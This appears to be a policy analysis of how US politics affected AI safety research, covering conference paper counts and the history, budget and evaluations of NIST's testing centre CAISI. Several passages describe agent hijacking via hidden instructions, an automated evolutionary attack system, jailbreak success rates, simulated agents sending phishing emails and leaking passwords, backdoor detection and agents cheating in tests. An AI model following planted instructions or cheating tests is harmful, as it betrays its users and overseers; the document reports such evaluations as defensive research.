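The two language-model counts differ in size mainly because one covers seven more conferences. As shares of accepted papers, they are almost the same: both are 1.5% for 2023, and for 2025 they are 6.4% and 6.1%. Both projects sorted papers into the same four classes and used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so they probably share many mistakes, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

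The two datasets categorize some papers differently. The three-conference dataset contains 298 papers on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Silva has only 127 from more than three times as many conferences, though over fewer years.

A broader definition changes the results much more. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2026), searched for keywords, then asked a language model whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics. Silva compared the two sets of labels for papers that appear in both. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, Silva's first round of labeling put only 27% in that class. Most of the rest went to reliability or general machine learning, often because the papers used "safe" in a technical sense.

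*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) shows how many irrelevant papers a keyword search can return. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added another 117 by following references from influential work. After reading them, they kept 383, about one in seven. Even this set was much broader than Silva's, since its largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data.

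Keyword searches can also miss relevant work. The three-conference dataset has 744 safety papers for 2025, but Stanford HAI's search found only 641 across six conferences, including the same three. Stanford's search must therefore have left at least 100 of the 744 out of its safety category. Many of these were probably about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The language-model counts include interpretability, but it would fit more naturally under Stanford's heading of transparency and explainability. For 2019, however, the keyword search found 162 papers on security and safety, while the language model found nine, so the keywords must cover a good deal of older work that the language model's narrower definition excludes.

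These choices can determine whether safety research appears to have grown faster or slower than other AI research. Applying the comparison formula for growing fields to Silva's counts for 2024 and 2025, with all other accepted papers as the comparison field, gives about 1.6, meaning that safety grew much faster than the rest. Stanford's safety count rose by only 23%, while the total number of papers at the six conferences rose by 36% according to Silva's corpus. That gives about 0.9, meaning that safety grew more slowly. Someone who saw only Stanford's keyword count could conclude that safety's share of papers had begun to shrink in the year Trump took office.

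### Whether relabelling could distort the counts

The 2025 figures are consistent with relabelling, which would slow the keyword count while the meaning-based language-model count kept rising. But the language-model count was already catching up in 2024, when it went from about a third of the keyword count to 70%. A shift in the field towards language models and interpretability explains this at least as well as politics does.

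Rewording an abstract is less likely to mislead a language model that reads all of it, though this depends on the new wording. A paper that replaces "safety" with "security", as Britain did when it renamed its institute, would probably remain in Silva's count, because the definition includes securing advanced systems against misuse. A paper that presents the same experiment as a study of reliability might be left out, because the model judges how central safety is by the motive given in the abstract. Authors can therefore remove their paper from the count by removing that motive, much as the scientists in Kempner's study edited their grant applications.

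Safety's growing popularity, by contrast, can raise the counts, because it gives authors a reason to mention safety in work they would have done anyway. Neither dataset separates such papers from new safety research, and the growth since 2023 probably includes both.

### How much of 2025 came too early

The table below groups the 2025 conferences by the month papers were due, using the totals in Silva's corpus. It leaves out EAAMO, which had only 15 papers.

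| Papers due | Conferences | Accepted papers | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2024 | AAAI, ICLR, NAACL | 7,580 | 38% |
| Late January 2025 | ICML, FAccT | 3,536 | 18% |
| Mid-February 2025 | ACL | 1,698 | 8% |
| May 2025 | NeurIPS, EMNLP, AIES | 7,331 | 36% |

Authors submitted 38% of the papers before the American election in November 2024. Another 18% were due within days of the inauguration, too late to start or abandon a project. Events after January 2025 could have affected only the remaining 45%. Most of these were due in May, less than four months into the new administration, and many of the experiments would have begun earlier. These figures cover all accepted papers, because Silva does not break down safety papers by both conference and year. Safety was gaining share, so a slightly larger share of safety papers may have come from the later conferences.

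A paper's wording can change after the research is finished, because authors may revise the title and abstract after a conference accepts it. A researcher worried about political attention in March 2025 could therefore still have reworded a paper from the previous autumn. The compilers of the three-conference dataset found 45 papers at ICML 2026 whose titles had changed substantially between submission and final version, but they do not report why.

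Papers for ICLR 2026 were due in September 2025 and papers for ICML 2026 in January 2026, eight and twelve months after the inauguration. Researchers therefore had time to drop a planned project and submit something else. Yet the share of papers on safety rose to 8.3% at these two conferences, from 6.1% at all three main conferences in 2025.

The number of safety papers also grew strongly. ICLR and ICML accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025. If safety had the same share there as at NeurIPS, about 430 of those were safety papers. The two conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, roughly 2.3 times as many. Part of the increase is due to the conferences' growth, since they accepted about 70% more papers overall than in 2025. A sudden withdrawal from safety research would still have shown up in these figures, and there is no sign of one.

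A slower decline could still be under way. A lost grant or an unfilled doctoral place takes years to reduce the number of papers, and the fall in gun research began six years after the Dickey amendment. The 2026 papers also predate that year's main events in AI policy, from the June executive order to the Super Intelligence Force.

### Why rising numbers do not settle the matter

Estimates of how many safety papers there would have been without the political change depend heavily on how past growth is projected. In Silva's data, the number of papers grew by a factor of 3.6 from 2023 to 2024 and 2.2 from 2024 to 2025, when it reached 1,282. Another increase by a factor of 3.6 would have produced about 2,100 papers in 2025, while another increase of 420 papers, the same as in 2024, would have produced 1,000. The actual number is 39% below the first estimate and 28% above the second.

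The slower growth has ordinary explanations. A few hundred new researchers can more than triple a field's output in a year if it starts from 160 papers, but tripling 580 papers requires far more people. The jump in 2024 was probably also partly a one-off response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, because it gave researchers a new kind of system to attack and repair. Growth then slowed in a year when most papers were finished or well advanced before politics could affect them.

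The total is also a poor guide to particular topics. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's corpus. The corpus has 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years and one on biological risk. Adding work on deceptive models and on keeping control of untrustworthy ones brings the count to 28 papers, or 1.3%, so the curve would not have visibly changed if all this work had stopped in 2025.

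The figure is low partly because safety research often appears outside the main conference tracks. Silva excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, as well as the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish many new tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to AI safety and that the newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. They had to collect papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to cover the field. The conference counts therefore measure how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

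The Trump administration attacked work on bias but did not object to research on making AI models explainable. If its hostility had already reduced publications in 2025, the number of papers on fairness and bias should have grown more slowly. It grew by 13%, and the number on transparency and explainability by 14%, according to Stanford HAI. Given the conference deadlines, we would expect similar growth whether or not the attacks had any later effect.

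### Countries and funders

A fall in American papers alongside growth elsewhere would be stronger evidence than any worldwide total. Stanford HAI reports this pattern for responsible AI as a whole. American papers fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. With China as the comparison field, the formula gives 0.2, an apparent American loss of 80%.

The fall is too large and too early for politics to explain most of it. About 65% of the 2025 papers at Stanford's six conferences were due by the end of January. Even if Trump's return had stopped every American submission after that date, the United States would still have had about 610 papers, far more than the reported figure. This estimate assumes that American output would otherwise have grown by 19%, the same as the whole field, and that American papers were spread evenly across the conferences.

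Something else must explain the difference, possibly the way papers were counted. The 2024 figure is exactly twice the 2025 figure, which may be a coincidence or the result of a change in how Stanford assigned papers to countries. A revision of the whole series is not the cause, because Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) had already given the same worldwide total of 1,278 papers for 2024.

Migration is another possible explanation. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the latest year. But the country still has more AI talent than any other, and a shortage of newcomers could hardly halve its output in a single year. Europe's count also fell in 2024 and 2025, although European governments had not turned against the field as the US government had. The country figures cannot measure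 political damage until someone checks the authors' affiliations. They also combine safety with fairness and privacy, and Stanford does not publish country figures for safety alone.

The three-conference dataset has the most detail on funding. Its compilers searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers and confirmed a link to a specialised safety organisation, training programme or funder in about 600. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, in 120 papers, and thanked no other philanthropic funder in more than ten. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

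Specialised safety organisations publish more papers than before, but their share of the total has fallen. They or their funders were involved in five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 that the compilers could retrieve for 2026. These are minimum figures, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Even so, most of the growth appears to come from researchers at other institutions who have taken up safety topics. These researchers may be less committed to the subject than specialists and quicker to leave it if grants or official approval move elsewhere, but the 2026 figures show no sign that they have left.

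The published results do not separate papers with federal grants from papers without them. Papers without grants would provide the missing comparison group, because hostility from Washington should affect federally funded researchers first. The papers' acknowledgements show which ones had federal grants.

### Estimates of the number of researchers

The number of people in the field might fall before the number of papers does. By one estimate, the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and related subjects. A later estimate from the same source was about 1,100 in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

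The estimator compiled a list of organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, then used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each worked on safety. The 2025 list had 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. Readers soon found errors in both directions. One group appeared twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 listed, while a member of a Cambridge institute thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. Readers also noted that the list omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

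Some of the increase since 2022 therefore reflects a more thorough search. The later list also has higher estimates for earlier years, and one reader inferred from the size of these revisions that the true 2025 total might be 50% to 100% higher than listed.

Even a doubling of technical staff is much smaller than the growth in publications. The three-conference dataset has 48 safety papers for 2022 and 744 for 2025, more than 15 times as many. This fits the finding that most authors now come from outside the specialised organisations, the only ones the staff estimate covers.

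There seems to be no comparable estimate for 2026, and the 2025 estimate could not have shown a political effect. It assumes that every organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, so a group that lost half its staff in 2025 would appear to have always been small. Staff losses would show up only if an organisation closed, and the technical list records three closures, all in 2024.

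## The US testing centre before June 2026: new name, money, staff and tests

Between January 2025 and May 2026, the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name and task list of the US government's AI testing centre. The centre still tested models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and its regular budget stayed at $10 million a year. Journalists could later confirm far fewer dismissals than were implied by a widely repeated February 2025 report that layoffs had "gutted" the centre. The biggest change was in which results the centre published. In 2024 it reported on models it had tested before release with its British counterpart, but its later reports on particular models dealt with Chinese ones.

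### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to study emerging risks and "address known impacts". The May 2024 strategic vision, summarised in the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, added technical research and a network of similar institutes in other countries.

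Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, presented a more concrete plan in June 2024, in slides that NIST published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). Her staff would test the most advanced models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security, and do basic research, for example on interpretability. National security therefore came first in the testing programme a year before the Trump administration rewrote the mandate. Kelly also defended safety work on commercial grounds, arguing that safety creates trust, which leads people to adopt AI. The national security focus and the commercial argument both reappeared in 2025, but without the word "safety".

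Outside researchers were the first to see the new vocabulary. The institute worked with companies, universities and nonprofits through a consortium of about 280 members, under an agreement that lists the skills it expects of them. In March 2025 NIST sent them a new version of the agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED article, reports that the new version dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed the development of tools for authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling synthetic material.

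The agreement covered joint work with the institute, so a university group could continue studying AI safety with its own money. How much research the new wording affected depends on how much the consortium was doing, which FedScoop reported in 2026 had been unclear since it was founded. Members could relabel most "AI safety" experiments as security research and continue them, much as many of the scientists in Kempner's survey relabelled their grants. But removing content authentication dropped a subject that no other item in the agreement obviously covers.

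In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name the standards, and NIST's main AI standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, was voluntary.

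The list of tasks below his remarks was much closer to the old programme. The table compares it with the three descriptions the Biden administration gave in 2023 and 2024.

| Task | Safety institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Direct tests, first for threats to national security | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
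| Guidelines | Testing, safety and security | Measuring and improving security |
| Work with developers | Feedback on their models | Voluntary agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government |
| Other federal agencies | General coordination | Joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Basic research | Interpretability, new ways to reduce risk | "Collaborative research" on using and securing commercial AI |
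| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication, guidance on detection | Not listed |
| Existing harms | "Address known impacts" | Not listed |
| International work | Network of institutes, shared tests | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign rules, American dominance of technical standards |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Capabilities, spread, hidden backdoors, foreign influence |

The first four rows describe much the same work in both periods. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could exclude loss of control over AI systems, which in 2025 was a more speculative danger than a model that helps a hacker. But the new list also includes evaluations of backdoors "and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Detecting one in a Chinese model requires methods that would also help detect deception in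 an American one, so Lutnick's list still covers part of the research on loss of control, with rivalry with China as the justification.

The centre's international work changed purpose the most. Kelly had planned to develop common tests and guidance with allied institutes, whereas Lutnick wanted CAISI to protect American companies from foreign regulators. The network of institutes survived but dropped "safety" from its own name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It later published a list of good practices for measuring AI systems, which NIST includes among its updates on CAISI.

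NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name at the end of May 2026, almost a year after it renamed the institute, and said the consortium's aims now included innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). Six task groups would work on different aspects of measuring and evaluating AI. In 2024 the consortium had five, two of them on capability evaluations and red-teaming.

### Who left in 2025

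Kelly resigned in February 2025, a year after her appointment. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters noted that she had negotiated the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their models before release. In her farewell post she called the institute's future "bright". The new administration had not yet said what it planned to do with the institute, and none of the institute's staff was invited to the Paris summit that month.

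On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises semiconductor factories. Axios wrote that these cuts meant the institute "is gutted", but gave no number for the institute's own staff.

The inference was reasonable at the time. Trump's officials were dismissing probationary employees across the government, who were recent hires with little job protection. Axios (2025) explained the next day that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Its reporters could not tell whether officials were targeting safety work or whoever was easiest to fire. The Hill reported that some employees had by then received verbal notice of their dismissal.

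On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number first reported. According to Axios's sources (2025), 42 of them worked on the semiconductor programme and none were technical staff. At most 31 people in the rest of NIST, including the institute, therefore lost their jobs in that round. Model evaluations are run mainly by engineers and scientists, who were probably not among those dismissed.

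Lawfare nevertheless repeated the larger figure, writing that Trump had "announced plans" to dismiss 497 people at NIST, although Axios had reported leaked preparations rather than an announcement. Fortune (2025) pointed out that deep cuts to the institute would seem inconsistent with Lutnick's position, since he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

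The count of 73 leaves out anyone who resigned because of the threat and anyone NIST dismissed later. Axios observed that technical experts who had lost a government job could easily find work in industry, and the same was true of those who only feared losing one. Kelly's is the only well-documented departure from the institute, and nobody can say how many others left without a staff list from before and after February 2025.

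By the end of the year the centre was trying to grow. On 19 December NIST invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and security experts to apply for work at CAISI (Smith 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Recruits would join as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofits. The advertised projects included breaking models' safeguards and measuring risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The advertisement is evidence that the administration wanted this work done, but it does not show how many people accepted. In March 2026 NIST staff were still asking the agency's outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster.

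### Budgets of $10 million, $15 million and $55 million

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). In a letter asking for more funding, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories put NIST's AI research and measurement at $55 million of this total, including $10 million for CAISI, the testing centre. The other $45 million pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST.

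The figure of $15 million comes from IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for a larger CAISI. It adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. The loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026, so half of it belongs to each year:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The money was meant for testing models and safeguards and for research on good practice. The loan was made before the name change, so it was not a reward for dropping "safety" from the centre's name. Unless Congress raises the regular budget, CAISI will have a third less to spend when the loan runs out.

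The regular budget did not fall under Trump. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts it at $10 million for fiscal 2026 and for each of the two years before. The loan raised the total by half around the time reporters were predicting the institute's end. But prices and AI researchers' salaries rose over the same period, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre seventeen assignments. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and $15 million for about 43, leaving nothing for outside contracts or the computing that large evaluations require.

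The proposals for the following years are all higher than the regular budget:

| Proposal | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| House bill H.R. 9363, as approved in committee in June 2026 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million |
| President's budget request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all tasks in the AI Action Plan | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of the eventual need | Close to $100 million |

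The president requested a base of $11 million and another $16 million for rapid tests of advanced models, evaluations of Chinese systems, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. This makes it unlikely that he wants to end the work. Trump's officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, so they were not simply reacting to that release.

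But a request is only a proposal to Congress, and the larger figures are rough. Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. IFP wants a larger budget, and its estimate depends on how much of the Action Plan the centre is supposed to carry out itself. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, agreed in July 2026 that CAISI needed more resources. He named higher private-sector pay as the main obstacle to recruiting testers, and it would be an obstacle under a friendly government too.

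### Public work before and after January 2025

The table lists the main items that NIST made public. Some dates are approximate because NIST's list of CAISI updates is undated.

| Date | Public work |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | First draft of guidance for developers on assessing and reducing risks |
| August 2024 | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing |
| Late 2024 | Two joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute |
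| January 2025 | Second draft of guidelines for developers, experiments on hijacking AI agents |
| After July 2025 | Account of work with American developers under the AI Action Plan |
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of three DeepSeek models |
| 12 December 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| By March 2026 | Research on agents that cheat in tests, draft guidelines on automated evaluations, papers on statistics and on monitoring models after release |
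| April–May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May 2026 | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

NIST's list has no entries between the hijacking experiments of January 2025 and the item that followed the July Action Plan. During those months, the institute lost its director, its staff expected dismissal and nobody had confirmed its mandate. Stem-cell scientists seem to have held back in a similar period of uncertainty. But the list is incomplete (it omits the Kimi evaluation), and staff may have run tests during the gap without publishing them.

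The centre researched agent security both before and after the gap. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. To study this, staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March 2026. They published their first experiments in January 2025, under the old name, along with improved code that other evaluators could use.

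The staff later automated the attacks. Their system, modelled on natural selection, generates many variants of an attack, keeps the ones that work best and modifies them again. They measure the strength of a model's defence by the number of rounds the system needs to defeat it. A fixed list of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker adapts after each failure. This is research on safeguards by any usual definition. The centre's change of name had no visible effect on the method, though the centre now uses the results to compare American models with Chinese ones.

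CAISI also used this technique in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

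Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". His satisfaction with the result does not make the measurement wrong, and the report also included information about American safeguards, since 8% is far from zero. The choice of subject was more plainly political, because the Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese models. The centre also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many as in the American models. This tests a model's behaviour, but has little to do with the dangerous capabilities that the institute originally set out to measure.

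The next report was less favourable to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in one set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but in one of the two mathematics tests it scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. CAISI published these figures alongside its general conclusion that the model lagged behind leading American ones, so officials do not appear to have removed inconvenient results from the report.

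The evaluation of DeepSeek appeared about eight months after the release of R1, the oldest of the three models it covered, while the Kimi report came out five weeks after its model's release. Much of the gain in speed came from reusing the first report's tests and methods, but an institute that had lost most of its technical staff would have struggled to produce the Kimi report. By April 2026 CAISI was testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the best models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

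The centre no longer published reports of this kind on American models. The two joint tests of 2024 examined models before release and gave outsiders a government assessment to compare with the developer's own. The three later reports cover models that anyone could already download. They are useful to companies considering a Chinese model, but provide no independent check on upcoming OpenAI or Anthropic models.

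### The count of more than 40 evaluations

In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The public record contains only five reports on particular models: the two joint tests and the three on Chinese systems. If each report counts as one evaluation, CAISI published about one in eight. Counting every model in the reports, including those used only for comparison, brings the total to roughly a dozen.

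The agreements with developers explain much of the difference. When the institute signed the first ones in 2024, NIST said they would allow joint research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. According to the March 2026 slides, such agreements let staff examine models before and after release and try to break their safeguards, which the companies' terms of service would otherwise forbid. CAISI then shares the results confidentially so that the developer can strengthen its defences.

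Most of the testing was therefore already out of public view before the June 2026 order to stop publishing evaluations. Companies have a reason to want this secrecy, since attackers can use a published weakness until someone fixes it. The practice also began under Biden, so secrecy alone is not a sign of political pressure. The exceptions were occasional public reports on new American models, which stopped after 2024.

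The total of 40 evaluations does not show whether testing rose or fell, because CAISI did not publish a yearly breakdown or say what counts as one evaluation. Separate cybersecurity and biology tests of one model could count as one evaluation or two. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, the average was about two a month until May 2026, but the staff could have tested steadily or done almost nothing in early 2025 and then hurried to catch up.

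Money and staff numbers are poor substitutes for the missing breakdown, because output could have risen or fallen with the same staff. IFP points out that most of the engineering work goes into building a set of tests, which can then run for years before needing major changes. A centre with a constant budget could therefore test more models each year. But the tests are becoming more laborious. Evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the best it can do, and may have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem or guessed.

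### Topics dropped, kept and added

CAISI clearly gave up work on AI-generated content, but NIST did not. According to the March 2026 slides, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory was still running tests of generated text, images and video, including deepfakes. It was also preparing tools and data to help forensic examiners recognise deepfakes, because the Action Plan had asked NIST to consider this. The work thus moved to another part of NIST, and its purpose changed from tracing misinformation to protecting evidence in court.

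The laboratory also continued a programme that NIST had announced in May 2024 to study the risks and effects of AI in use, so the attack on "responsible AI" did not end all study of social effects at the agency. Eight months after the Action Plan called for a revision of the risk framework, NIST still listed the revision as future work.

Interpretability remained among the centre's assignments, though it appears in neither the hiring notice nor the March 2026 slides. The AI Action Plan called for a research programme on the subject led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI as a partner. IFP estimates that even a centre with $26 million a year would lack the capacity to work with DARPA, so CAISI could probably contribute little on its actual budget. The institute does not seem to have published anything on interpretability in 2024 either. If the centre never did the research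 Kelly had planned, a comparison of publications before and after January 2025 would miss the loss. Universities and companies study interpretability intensively, so any damage to the field was probably small.

CAISI continued testing for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, with more partners. It leads a group of specialists from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and other bodies, who can contribute knowledge that a small civilian centre lacks. The group also passes its findings to national security agencies. Of the old programme's work, these tests are the closest to dangerous-capability research and the hardest for outsiders to judge, because CAISI publishes little about them.

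The added work is mostly about competition. Besides testing Chinese models, CAISI tracks how widely companies and governments adopt them and assesses how far they trail American ones. By March 2026 it was also planning guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of theirs. Some of this is useful for safety, since a country has to watch the models anyone can download to know when a dangerous capability will become freely available. But measuring political bias in Chinese models' answers or counting downloads takes up the time of the same few specialists. With seventeen assignments and a flat regular budget, CAISI could lose safety research to these tasks even if no official orders it to stop.

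## The June 2026 order to stop publishing model evaluations

In early June 2026 White House officials told CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. This is the clearest case of politicians intervening in the output of AI safety research. But the centre continued testing, and about six weeks later it was publishing again, at least on Chinese models. It published no reports on new American models after the order, but it had not published any since 2024 anyway.

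### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, began work as CAISI's director on Monday, 20 April 2026. By Thursday the White House had pushed him out, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department said it had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Both accounts could be true, and neither mentions an objection to the tests he planned to run.

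The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, to head the centre. He resigned on 20 July, a departure that Axios called abrupt. A Commerce official told ExecutiveGov that the appointment had been interim from the start, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Instead Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre and still held both jobs in early November.

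Engineers can run tests without a permanent director, but someone has to approve the results for publication, and that step had caused long delays before. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. The staff's working speed therefore explains little of the eight-month wait for the public report.

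### The May notice and Executive Order 14409

The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials told CAISI to remove its May announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while they completed the executive order on AI security (reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. Neither article suggests that the agreements lapsed, so the deletion probably affected what the public knew without changing which models CAISI could test.

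Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills. According to the text in the Federal Register, they must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not forbid CAISI to publish, and the classified process covers only cyber capabilities, not biology or chemistry.

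The Congressional Research Service observed that the order relied on existing budgets and did not make clear who would do the technical work of building the benchmark. CAISI was an obvious candidate because it had tested models for hacking skills since 2024. But a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, issued three days after the order, named security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

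On 9 June the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. All the sources were anonymous, and nobody has published the instruction. The article uses both "asked" and "told", so it is unclear whether CAISI received a formal command or a strong request. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together. In her printed remarks, she neither denied the halt nor gave a reason for it.

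Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a large role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The letter shows that support for CAISI's public work extended beyond Democrats and safety advocates.

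### What the centre published after the halt

The centre "has stopped publishing its research", according to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026). The table lists the known publications by month, but it may be incomplete because NIST's own lists omit some items.

| Month in 2026 | Political events | Public output |
|---|---|---|
| May | Removal of the notice on three testing agreements | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (1 May) |
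| June | Executive order (2 June), reported halt (9 June), Budd's letter (26 June) | No model report known |
| July | Fall's resignation (20 July) | GLM-5.2 assessment (17 July), Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI (23 July) |
| August | Completion of the secret review framework (1 August) | Update of the Kimi K3 assessment (12 August) |
| September | Order to replace "AI" with "SI" (29 September) | None known |
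| October | Reported plan to move senior staff to the White House | DualChem chemistry benchmark, published by Scale AI |
| November | Reports of informal White House supervision | Draft guidance on measuring uplift (24 November) |

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after news of the halt. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and released the findings nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. It roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at hacking. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to hijack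 than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI published both the full 21-page assessment and a summary.

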